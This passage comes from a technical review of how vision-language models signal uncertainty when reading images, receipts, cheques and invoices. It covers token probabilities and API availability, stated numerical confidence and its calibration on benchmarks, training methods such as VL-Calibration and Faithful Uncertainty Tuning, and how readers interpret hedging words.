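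Kaltchenko presents the study as a proof of concept and gives no precision or recall. The design also favours the method, because the students saw the highlighting while they worked and repeatedly skipped passages with low entropy. They could have missed confident misreadings in those passages, which would make the windows seem to catch a larger share of the errors than they did.

The errors they found are also mostly confusions between similar marks, where several readings are plausible and entropy should rise. The study provides little evidence about fluent substitutions, such as one person's name for another's. Gardella and colleagues' question about the probabilities of invented words remains open.

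### Photographs of food in poor light

The motion-blur result cited earlier is part of Ferdous's July 2026 comparison of token probabilities and stated confidence. The models answered multiple-choice questions about photographs of food, so they did not have to read any text in the images.

Ferdous showed 100 photographs to two small VLMs, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, and asked them to choose the right dish from four names. Ferdous then repeated the questions with six kinds of damage to the photographs (compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation and loss of resolution), each at three strengths. Including the unaltered photographs, there were 19 conditions and 3,800 answers. To measure stated confidence, Ferdous prompted the models for a number from 0 to 100.

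Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. Its token probabilities had an AUROC above 0.9 in 14 of the 17 conditions where the model made any errors. The table shows some of these conditions.

| Photographs | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strongest compression | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
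| Strongest glare | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Strongest loss of resolution | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Low light, mild | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Low light, moderate | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Low light, severe | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Most of these values are based on very few errors. Outside severe low light, the model gave about 65 wrong answers in 1,800, and in each of six conditions it gave only one. With a single error, AUROC is the share of correct answers that scored higher than that error. Ferdous calls the gap between the two signals statistically robust in four conditions, but the model made only one error in each of them.

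The evidence for the gap is stronger in conditions with more errors. When resolution was reduced the most, with about eight wrong answers, the 95% interval was 0.30 to 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.88 to 1.00 for token probability.

The result was weaker for SmolVLM. The AUROC of its token probabilities ranged from 0.54 to 0.96 and exceeded 0.9 in only four of the 19 conditions. Ferdous could not compare the token probabilities with stated confidence, because the model produced a usable confidence number in only one of 15 trial attempts.

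Both signals failed in severe low light, where the photographs had 15% of their original brightness and added noise. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, about the level of guessing, but its average stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its average token probability by 0.06. The interval for the AUROC of token probability, 0.48 to 0.75, included 0.5, the level of chance. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42, with an AUROC of 0.54. For Qwen2-VL-2B, this condition produced about 78 errors, more than all other conditions combined, so the failure is the best-measured result in the study.

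A temperature fitted on unaltered photographs worsened Qwen2-VL-2B's calibration on some degraded ones. Ferdous fitted it to the model's stated confidence on a separate set of unaltered photographs, then applied it in every condition. On unaltered photographs, stated confidence was about 0.90 but the model was right 99% of the time, so the fitted temperature of 0.5 raised confidence and reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe low light, where confidence was already far too high, the same adjustment raised it further and increased the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756. The ECE also increased in four other conditions, all with moderate or strong damage. An adjustment fitted on clean scans could likewise worsen calibration on poor ones.

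Ferdous recommends checking an image's quality before giving it to the model, which seems sensible for documents too. But the AUROCs above 0.9 may not carry over to reading, because choosing among four dishes named in the prompt is a much narrower task than transcribing a page. On invoice fields, token probabilities have reached an AUROC of only 0.705.

### Which products return the scores

Anyone who runs an open-weight VLM (one with downloadable parameters) can record the probability of every token. Users of commercial models can get these probabilities only if the provider's programming interface (API) returns them, and in 2026 several of the main APIs did not.

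OpenAI's API reference page *Create a model response* lists token probabilities as an optional addition to the output, so a program gets them only if it asks. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as it stood in late November 2026, tells developers to remove that request unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack this setting, so their users can't get the probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have it, but developers must choose between token probabilities and a model that reasons before answering. The guide does not cover GPT-6.2.

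Token probabilities may also be unavailable to programs that extract invoice fields. These programs often require the output to follow a fixed JSON structure so that other software can process it. In January 2026, a developer reported in a thread titled *GPT-5.1/5.2* on OpenAI's forum that the list of probabilities came back empty whenever a fixed structure was required. The report concerns older models, and the problem may no longer exist.

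Google has stopped offering token probabilities for its newest Gemini models. Dong's tutorial announced the feature in July 2025 for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash. By April 2026, developers in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* were reporting that it had worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 and then stopped. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, on Google's developer forum, a user called J_Kvt asked whether the missing log-probabilities were a bug. J_Kvt was told that the system was working as intended and that 3.X models no longer return them, but could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

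Google's documentation is less clear. In September 2026, Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* still listed the log-probability settings, with up to 20 alternatives per token, but did not say which models support them. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* had a section on log-probabilities in May 2025, but by August 2026 the corresponding part of the Japanese version, *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, described only the random seed. Neither these pages nor the forum reply establishes whether Gemini 4 supports log-probabilities.

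Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models with software written for OpenAI's API. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* states that this route ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves their field in the response empty. A program that requests them therefore gets no error message, and its developer may notice only on finding the field empty. The page does not describe log-probabilities in Anthropic's own API.

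Some specialized document services do return scores for words. One such company, Extend, announced in May 2026 (*OCR word confidence on parse chunk and block metadata*) that its service gives the minimum and average word confidence for each region of a page, and the score of every word on request. The minimum is useful because an average can hide a low score. In a block of 100 words with 99 at 0.99 and one at 0.30, the average is 0.98. For some regions the service produces no word scores and leaves the minimum and average empty. The announcement doesn't explain how Extend calculates the scores or how often a word with a score of 0.9 is correct.

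Someone who photographs a letter in a chat app has less information than any of these developers, because chat apps ordinarily show only the finished text. A digit with a probability of 51% looks the same in that text as one with a probability of 99.9%. The user can still ask the model how sure it is.

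## Confidence stated as a number

When a user asks a model how sure it is, the model usually answers with a number from 0 to 100, which papers call verbalized confidence. Almost any chat app can produce such a number, but the number's reliability differs greatly between models. Some small vision-language models, like the one Ferdous tested on photographs of food, give nearly the same number for every image.

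### How a model produces the number

Some researchers ask models for an answer and a confidence together. Xuan and colleagues told models to reason step by step and then write an answer and a percentage, each between labelled tags. Others ask for the confidence in a second prompt, after the model has answered. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) used a second prompt, and a program took the first whole number in the reply and divided it by 100. Depending on the model and benchmark, 4% to 11% of replies contained no number, typically because the model wrote a phrase such as "somewhat confident".

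Researchers treat these missing numbers differently. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* leaves them out, *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts each as 50, and *CARLAR Influence* (Choi, Paul and Singh, 2026) counts each as 0. A correct answer without a number can therefore be excluded from one analysis and count as severe underconfidence in another.

When a model states its confidence as a number, it generates that number as text, just as it generates the answer, without counting how often it has been right before. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) makes the general point that a language model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from how often they are right when they do.

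The confidence number a model states can carry information about its answer, because the decoder generates the number with access to the image and the preceding text. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that language models form their stated confidence while they generate the answer, and that it reflects more than the token probabilities. But the paper also reports that text-only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

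The wording of the request can affect a model's stated confidence as much as the image does. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026), two small VLMs answered questions about scenes in dense fog. Qwen3-VL-2B was right 22% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 90% with the main wording. That average fell to 73% when the prompt asked how likely the answer was to be correct, and rose to 96% when the prompt told the model to give a low number if the image was too unclear. InternVL3.5-2B was right 26% of the time, and its averages for the same three wordings were 94%, 99% and 90%, so each change from the main wording moved the two models' confidence in opposite directions.

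Wording sometimes has a smaller effect. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the stated confidence of five small text-only models was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Rephrasing the request changed this gap by less than 10 points for four of the five.

### Questions about images

Xuan and colleagues tested commercial and open-weight VLMs on problems from many academic subjects, video questions, factual questions about images, and visual mathematics. None of these tasks scores transcription. The table shows some results on the academic problems (MMMU-Pro) and on two mathematics benchmarks.

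| Model | MMMU-Pro: accuracy | MMMU-Pro: ECE | MathVista: accuracy | MathVista: ECE | MathVision: accuracy | MathVision: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 50.0% | 0.242 | 56.0% | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 | 48.5% | 0.388 | 52.4% | 0.327 |
| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 46.7% | 0.474 | 51.0% | 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 47.9% | 0.485 | 43.0% | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.8% | 0.392 | 49.9% | 0.466 | 40.8% | 0.580 |

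Most of the models were badly overconfident. On MathVision, GPT-4.1 was right 43% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.535. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence was about 96%.

OpenAI's o3 did much better, only partly because it was more accurate. On MathVista, o3 and Qwen2.5-VL 72B were both right about half the time, but o3's ECE was roughly half as large. Xuan and colleagues credit the training of o3 and o4-mini to use images in their reasoning, whereas o1 reasons mainly in text. They had only these two models of that kind, both closed, so they could not examine the cause. This training also does not guarantee good calibration, since o4-mini's ECE on MathVista was 0.388.

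They also gave models the same content in two forms, such as a mathematical function plotted as a curve or written as a formula. For GPT-4.1, the ECE on mathematics was 0.111 with images and 0.007 with text. For o3, it was 0.088 and 0.075. Models found the mathematics easier in text, and many still stated high confidence when the image made it harder. However, this test measures the reading of graphs, so it is weak evidence about reading words.

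In another test, the researchers put the whole question inside the image, so a model had to read it before answering. Accuracy and calibration both got worse, even for o3 and o4-mini, and the instruction-tuned models had ECEs above 0.4. The models still had to solve the problem, so the test doesn't show how many wrong answers began with a misreading.

A more elaborate prompt slightly improved calibration and accuracy. Xuan and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL 72B to describe the image and rate its confidence in the description before answering the question. On the images from the two-form comparison, this lowered the ECE from 0.431 to 0.365 and raised accuracy from 53.7% to 57.0%.

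Dang and colleagues used AUROC to compare stated confidence with the probability of the chosen option's token on six sets of multiple-choice questions about images. On three general benchmarks (MMBench, MMStar and ConBench), token probability had a higher AUROC than stated confidence for all seven models. GPT-4o's AUROC on MMBench was 0.91 for token probability and 0.70 for stated confidence. On ConBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.36, which means it tended to state higher confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

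Neither signal is better on every task. The order reversed for several models on MMMU-Pro, the hardest set. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's stated confidence scored 0.72, against 0.57 for its token probabilities, and InternVL2.5-4B's scored 0.78, against 0.32.

Newer models vary just as widely, at least on text. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested leading models in July 2026 on 200 text-only multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, and was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. By the formula given earlier, a model that always answered "50%" would score 0.25.

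Stated confidence can also be well calibrated when a model extracts facts. In *Unknown is not normal* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether clinical findings were present or absent in written notes, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.014 before any adjustment. The model received the notes as text, so it did not have to read handwriting or poor scans.

### Fields in damaged documents

The main evidence on documents comes from *Can You Trust the Confidence?* (August 2026), which introduced the benchmark ConfBench. Most document benchmarks consist largely of clean pages, on which models make too few errors to show whether answers given with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. ConfBench therefore uses a varied set of documents damaged in 20 controlled ways, which produced 1,346 variants and more than 70,000 evaluations of individual fields. The paper tested four proprietary and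 three open-weight VLMs, using both stated confidence and token probabilities.

The models ranged from near-perfectly calibrated to severely overconfident. Within Anthropic's Claude family, more capable models gave steadily better confidence scores. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface returns no token probabilities, so the Claude results probably rest on stated confidence, which is a good reason not to dismiss stated confidence in general. Across families, the number of parameters was a poor guide to calibration, so a user can't assume that a larger model from another company states its confidence more reliably.

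Better calibration in the stronger Claude models wouldn't prove that a reviewer could find their errors more easily, because even a model that gives every answer the same confidence score becomes better calibrated as its accuracy rises towards that score.

The models' confidence was more accurate when they received an OCR engine's output along with the page image, plausibly because a disagreement between the image and the OCR text marks a field as doubtful. Recalibrating each model separately made its scores more suitable for a fixed threshold but didn't improve the order in which a reviewer would check the fields.

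ConfBench's 70,000 evaluations are less varied than they appear. If the researchers applied nearly every kind of damage to every document, the 1,346 variants come from only about 67 originals. The benchmark would then give detailed evidence of how confidence changes with damage, but less evidence of how it differs between layouts.

On invoices, stated confidence is about as good as token probability at separating correct readings from wrong ones. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.692 for stated confidence and 0.705 for token probability on DocILE, a benchmark with 55 kinds of field on which leading models got 26% of fields wrong. An AUROC of 0.692 means that a correct field gets a higher stated confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time. This helps somewhat in choosing which fields to check, but many errors remain among the confident readings.

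Choi and colleagues at the bank BNY found a case in which a confidence threshold was almost useless. A cheque gives its amount in both figures and words. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet for both amounts on 243 cheques where the two annotated amounts differed or one was blank. For the amount in figures, the expected calibration error of stated confidence was 0.43 for GPT-4.1 and 0.65 for Claude.

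Accepting only amounts with a stated confidence of at least 0.9 lowered accuracy. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 67.9% over all the cheques to 63.5% over the 85.6% that were accepted. About 76 of its 78 errors passed the threshold, while about 33 of the 35 rejected amounts were correct. Claude's accuracy fell from 38.3% to 35.4%.

How the study handles blank fields may explain many of those wrongly rejected amounts. On 72 cheques, the amount in figures had no annotation, and the researchers counted its true value as zero. They also counted a missing confidence as zero. A model that correctly found no amount and stated no confidence would therefore be recorded as making a correct reading with zero confidence. This doesn't explain why nearly all the errors had scores of 0.9 or more.

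In separate runs, the confidence scores from Microsoft's Azure OCR service were more useful. In the GPT-4.1 run, the same threshold raised accuracy from 92.2% to 98.6%, with 58.0% of the amounts accepted. The runs show that a threshold can work on cheques, but not which system reads them better, because they started at different accuracies.

The models sometimes returned the same value for both amounts even though the annotations differed. GPT-4.1 did this on 55 cheques in the confidence test. Its stated confidence in the amount in figures averaged 94.9 on those cheques, compared with 83.7 overall. A bank that picks cheques for review based on low stated confidence or conflicting amounts could miss these errors, because the confidence is high and the output shows no conflict.

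### Correcting the number afterwards

Platt scaling can also correct much of the overconfidence in stated numbers. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues tested it on questions about medical images, such as X-rays and CT scans, in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026). For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it reduced the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions, such as those with a yes or no answer, and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones.

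The rescaling was strictly increasing, so AUROC did not change. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it stayed at 0.600 on closed questions and 0.710 on open ones. Changing the prompt improved calibration much less than rescaling did. The most successful variant, which asked for several candidate answers with a confidence for each, still had an ECE of 0.356 on open questions.

### Training separate visual and reasoning confidence

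A single number doesn't show whether a model doubts what it saw or what it concluded from it. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained VLMs to state the two separately. The model describes the image, reasons about the question and answers it, then writes one score for the description (v) and one for the reasoning (r). A program combines them with the harmonic mean:

Φ = 2vr / (v + r)

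If v is 0.3 and r is 0.9, Φ is 0.45, while the ordinary average is 0.6. The lower score counts for more, which makes sense because sound reasoning can't make up for a wrong reading of the image.

The training method is reinforcement learning. The model generates several responses to each question, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. The reward has three parts:

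R = λ₁y − λ₂(Φ − y)² − λ₃(v − s)²

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the λs are weights. The second term is the squared error used in the Brier score, so a confident wrong answer gets a larger penalty than a hesitant one. The third term compares the visual confidence with s, an estimate of how certain the model's perception was.

Xiao and colleagues needed this estimate because nobody had marked the image descriptions as right or wrong. They calculated it from two quantities:

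S = log D − log H

D measures how much the model's token probabilities change when a program hides 80% of the image patches. H is the average entropy of the tokens in the description. S is high when the description depends on the image and the model has few close alternatives. Rescaling S to the range from 0 to 1 gives s.

They trained on 12,000 visual reasoning problems and tested on thirteen benchmarks, mostly visual mathematics and reasoning. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the average ECE fell from 0.421 to 0.098 and AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.763. The strongest competing method reached an ECE of 0.167 and an AUROC of 0.694. Accuracy also rose, from 51.6% to 72.7%, so part of the fall in ECE comes from better answers. The higher AUROC shows the training did more than rescale the confidence scores.

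These gains may not carry over to transcription. A fluent misreading can depend on the image and still have low entropy, and the third part of the reward would then favour high visual confidence. Qwen3-VL-8B made such errors on the Greek editions described earlier, where its wrong words depended heavily on the image. The reward's term for the overall answer would penalize such an error, but only during training, when the correct answer is known.

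### Testing whether the number depends on the reasoning

The model writes its confidence after its description, reasoning and answer, but the number may have little to do with them. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* on Qwen3-VL-4B and on the version Xiao and colleagues trained. They call the description, reasoning and answer together the trajectory.

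They replaced one part of the trajectory with a different version and kept the rest the same. For each version, they recorded the probability of every score from 0 to 10. They then compared the two sets of probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The table shows how often the divergence on four visual mathematics benchmarks was at most 0.1, meaning that the confidence barely changed.

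| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | After VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Image description | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The original model usually changed its confidence when the reasoning changed, but often didn't when the answer changed. After the calibration training, its confidence responded less to all three parts. If the same were true for invoices, a model would often give similar confidence to a total of 1,250.00 and a total of 12,500.00 on the same page.

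Next, the researchers hid a growing share of the trajectory from the model as it wrote its confidence. Its stated confidence fell slightly as they hid up to 75%, then rose when they hid everything. If the confidence depended on the trajectory, it should have kept falling. The rise is hard to interpret, though, because a model in ordinary use never has to rate an answer that it can't see.

The last test used the model's own expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck", which appeared in 22.5% of the original model's trajectories and 57.2% of the trained model's. Yang and colleagues measured confidence in the final answer just before each such phrase and again at the end of the sentence. Confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49.0% for the trained model, and it did not generally fall in either. This test provides weaker evidence than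 the replacement test because "wait" may introduce a useful correction, after which confidence in the final answer should rise.

Yang and colleagues turned the first two tests into measures called Trajectory-Grounding Scores (TGS). Both use the average confidence implied by the probabilities of the possible scores c:

μ = Σ (c / 10) · P(c), for c from 0 to 10

TGS-self is the average of μ with the model's own trajectory visible minus μ with all of it hidden. TGS-pair is the average of μ for a correct version of the trajectory minus μ for a flawed one. The researchers made the flawed versions by inserting a single error, such as a wrong count in the image description or an arithmetic mistake. Both scores can range from −1 to 1. A score near zero means the trajectory hardly affects the confidence, and a negative TGS-self means hiding the trajectory raises it.

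| Model | ECE | AUROC | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.432 | 0.537 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| The same after VL-Calibration | 0.116 | 0.764 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.402 | 0.561 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| The same after VL-Calibration | 0.081 | 0.768 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

The training greatly improved ECE and AUROC, but both trajectory scores fell. After training, the 4B model's average confidence was only about five points higher (on a scale of 100) for a correct version than for one with an inserted error. Confidence changed least in response to errors in the image description, the part closest to reading.

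A model can have a low ECE and a TGS near zero if it estimates how hard a question is without checking its answer. Suppose it gets 90 of 100 easy questions and 50 of 100 hard ones right, and always states 90% confidence for easy questions and 50% for hard ones. Its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.74. But its confidence depends only on the image and the question, so hiding or altering the trajectory does not change it, and both TGS values are 0.

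The same could happen with sharp and blurred invoices. A reviewer could use stated confidence to pick out the blurred invoices and check them first, but not to find the errors within one, because its correct and misread fields would have the same score.

Most of Yang and colleagues' benchmarks involve mathematics, and their models are small. They also found similarly low scores for InternVL3.5-8B, but its language model comes from the Qwen family too. Larger models' confidence may depend more on what they have written.

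### Testimony or measurement

ECE and AUROC both treat a stated 95% as a prediction to compare with results. *Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper, argues that applying calibration to such statements is a category error. On this view, calibration suits signals that resemble measurements, such as token probabilities, but a VLM that says "I'm 95% sure" about an image is giving testimony, like a witness reporting what they saw. People judge witnesses by their reasons and by whether they become less certain when contrary evidence appears.

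The paper proposes three standards based on this idea. A model's stated confidence should respond to evidence against its report, match the reasons it gives, and be coherent across images and text. As an illustration, Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 30 images, some with added noise or partly covered. It also faced objections and pressure without evidence. The model gave specific visual reasons for its answers, but its confidence stayed close to the maximum when the images were mildly damaged.

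A statement can be testimony and still have a track record, so the charge of a category error is too strong. Weather forecasters also state probabilities, and Glenn Brier published his score in 1950 to verify such forecasts. Someone processing thousands of invoices needs that kind of track record. The 30-image test has a related weakness. Confidence should follow accuracy rather than image quality, so the model's high confidence on mildly damaged images was justified if it still classified them correctly.

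For judging a single reading, the model's stated reason is more useful than its track record. A reviewer can check a reason such as "the last digit has a closed loop" against the page, which isn't possible with "95%". The reviewer could also cover the digit and ask again. If the model still gives the same digit and 95%, that confidence didn't come from the digit.

Choi and colleagues ran part of such a test on cheques. They blacked out the amount in figures but left the amount in words visible, and GPT-4.1 returned equal amounts for the two fields on 73.7% of the cheques, up from 5.3% with the full image. They asked for confidence only in separate experiments, so it is unknown whether confidence would have fallen when the figures were hidden.

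## Hedging words and how readers interpret them

Few people who photograph a letter or a receipt ask the model for a confidence percentage. They just read the answer, so its wording has to convey any doubt through hedges such as "appears to read" or "possibly". Hedges fit into ordinary sentences and require no access to token probabilities, but they help only if the model uses them for doubtful answers and readers understand them roughly as intended.

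### Decisiveness, intrinsic confidence and error

A hedge can match the model's own uncertainty and still mislead the reader about how often the model is wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) defines the quantities involved.

Decisiveness is how sure an answer sounds, or more exactly the probability a reader would give to its being true from the wording alone. Researchers usually have another language model estimate it. Intrinsic confidence is how consistently the model gives the same answer when someone samples it repeatedly:

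C(A) = 1 − (number of samples that contradict A) / k

Here A is the answer and k is the number of samples.

Faithfulness is the agreement between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence. For a response with n assertions, it is one minus the average gap between them:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) · Σᵢ |Dᵢ − Cᵢ|

Dᵢ is the decisiveness of assertion i, and Cᵢ is the model's intrinsic confidence in it. A faithfulness of 1 means the two match perfectly. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so a developer can calculate faithfulness without transcribing anything by hand, unlike the error rate.

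Suppose a faded receipt is dated 13 May, and a VLM reads it ten times with random sampling. Six readings give "18 May" and four give "13 May", so intrinsic confidence in "18 May" is 0.6. If all ten readings of another receipt dated 13 May give "18 May", intrinsic confidence in that date is 1. The table assumes that readers treat a plain statement as certain and take "probably" to mean 60%.

| Ten readings of "13 May" | Wording | Decisiveness | Intrinsic confidence | Faithfulness |
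|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six "18 May", four "13 May" | "The date is 18 May" | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Six "18 May", four "13 May" | "The date is probably 18 May" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Ten "18 May" | "The date is 18 May" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ten "18 May" | "The date is probably 18 May" | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

When the ten readings split six to four, "probably" is faithful and warns the reader that the date may be wrong, as it is here. When all ten agree on the wrong date, stating it plainly is perfectly faithful. Adding "probably" would help the reader more, but it lowers faithfulness to 0.6. Yona and colleagues call such confident errors honest mistakes and expect only greater knowledge to remove them, which for a VLM would mean better reading.

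When a model misreads text fluently, its confident wording may often match its actual confidence. With the invented odds used earlier, about 95% of samples would misread "theme" as "them", so wording that reflected those odds would present "them" as almost certain.

Faithful wording reflects the error rate only if the model's intrinsic confidence is well calibrated. "Probably" is faithful for dates with an intrinsic confidence of 0.6, and it informs the reader correctly if 60% of those dates are right. If only 30% are right, the word is still faithful but makes the model sound twice as accurate as it is.

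### Averaging across confidence levels

Average faithfulness can be high even if a model never hedges. Suppose a model reads 100 dates and states every one plainly. If its intrinsic confidence is 1 for 90 of them and 0.5 for the other ten, its average faithfulness is 0.95.

Conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG) is a version of the score that groups responses by intrinsic confidence, usually into ten ranges of equal width, averages faithfulness within each group, and then averages the group results. A small group of doubtful answers therefore counts as much as a large group of consistent ones. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5 if its answers cover the whole range of confidence. Yona and colleagues report that current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

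They also describe 0.5 as the cMFG score of a model whose wording is independent of its confidence, which is right if the model never hedges. But if every answer sounds 50% sure, the score is 0.75, because confidence levels spread evenly from 0 to 1 are on average 0.25 away from 0.5. Such a model would outscore the typical current one, even though its wording reveals nothing about any particular answer. A high cMFG is therefore good evidence that wording reflects confidence only if the hedges also differ between answers.

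### Hedging by default and on request

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared hedges with correctness instead of intrinsic confidence. They trained a small model on human ratings to turn a sentence such as "I think it was 1987" into a confidence score. They then used it to score many language models' answers to SimpleQA, a set of hard, text-only factual questions. Each model answered once without special instructions and once with instructions to hedge when uncertain. The table compares these hedges with the confidence the models stated as a number.

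| Model | AUROC of hedges, by default | AUROC of hedges, on request | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

By default, the wording of three of these five models separated right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing. Asking for hedges helped Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B a great deal but GPT-5 hardly at all. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges were far more informative than its numerical confidence, while the reverse was true of GPT-5, so neither form of confidence is better in general. Tao and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so these values include credit for declining questions the models would have got wrong.

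The human ratings behind the scores vary less than real readers' opinions. The researchers collected 50,000 ratings of hedged sentences and kept only the 12,762 that were close to the average for the intended level of confidence. They acknowledge that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably suggest either 30% or 70%.

### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT) trains a model on its own answers with suitable hedges added. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 factual text questions. For each answer, they calculated the share of the other samples that did not contradict it.

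They then translated this share into words, using a scale based on research into how people interpret such phrases. A share between 0.55 and 0.70 became "likely", one between 0.80 and 0.90 became "very likely", and anything above 0.90 became "certain". The date that six of ten readings agreed on would be "likely". Another language model worked the phrase into the answer, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on the results. In a simpler variant, they added a short sentence such as "It is likely." at the end. Neither variant requires knowing which answers are correct.

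The table gives cMFG scores on PopQA, the set of questions that supplied the training data, using questions held back for testing.

| Model | Default | Asked to hedge | FUT, hedge within the sentence | FUT, hedge at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Training improved faithfulness much more than prompting did. The gains carried over to two other question sets, where OLMo 2 13B scored 0.76 and 0.77 for faithfulness with hedges inside the sentence. Its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

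Uniform hedging could reach 0.75, which makes the scores less impressive, but the trained model's hedges did vary with the answer. When OLMo 2 13B named the director of *Anything Else*, it called Woody Allen "very likely" in some samples and a different name "almost impossible" in another.

Some of these sentences would be odd in a transcription. Someone who wants the date on a receipt has little use for "it is almost impossible that the date is 18 May". More than half of the answers from the trained OLMo 2 13B contained "impossible" or "almost impossible", because the questions were hard and its answers often contradicted each other.

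The training also made the model sound too unsure of some answers that it gave consistently, and these cases produced the largest losses in faithfulness. This could be a serious weakness in reading, where most of the text is easy and needless hedges on correct words could outnumber the useful ones. Eikema and colleagues also warn that a model can still be confidently wrong after this training.

Tao and colleagues had mixed results with similar training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 8,000 hedged answers to 200 SimpleQA questions. On the remaining SimpleQA questions, the AUROC of the model's default hedges rose only from 0.48 to 0.58. On NQ-Open, an easier set that they hadn't used in training, it rose from 0.50 to 0.73.

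### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

If a model used "probably" differently from people but consistently, its users could learn what the word means in its answers. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, May 2026) tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of text-only questions. For each hedge, Liu and Cohan averaged the model's intrinsic confidence in the sentences containing that hedge. If "probably" appeared in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its value for that model and task would be 0.8.

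These values were fairly stable within a task. When Liu and Cohan used them to predict intrinsic confidence on new questions from the same set, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. On questions from other sets, it was between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A user who has learned from invoices how much confidence a model's "probably" indicates might therefore misjudge the same word when the model reads handwritten letters.

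The models' hedges also differed little in value. Within a set of questions, the standard deviation of the hedges' values averaged only 8% to 29% of their mean, even though intrinsic confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1. Telling models that they had good access to their own uncertainty further reduced the spread of hedge values in the four models tested.

Most models' hedges ranked in a similar order across tasks, largely because Liu and Cohan also counted the absence of a hedge as a marker. When they excluded that marker, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For these models, whether an answer has a hedge is more informative than which hedge it has.

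All this evidence comes from text-only questions, so it doesn't show whether a VLM hedges more when a digit is blurred. Tao and colleagues name multimodal settings as a subject for future research. A VLM may misread a digit that is clearly visible, an error that can't occur when a model recalls a fact without an image.

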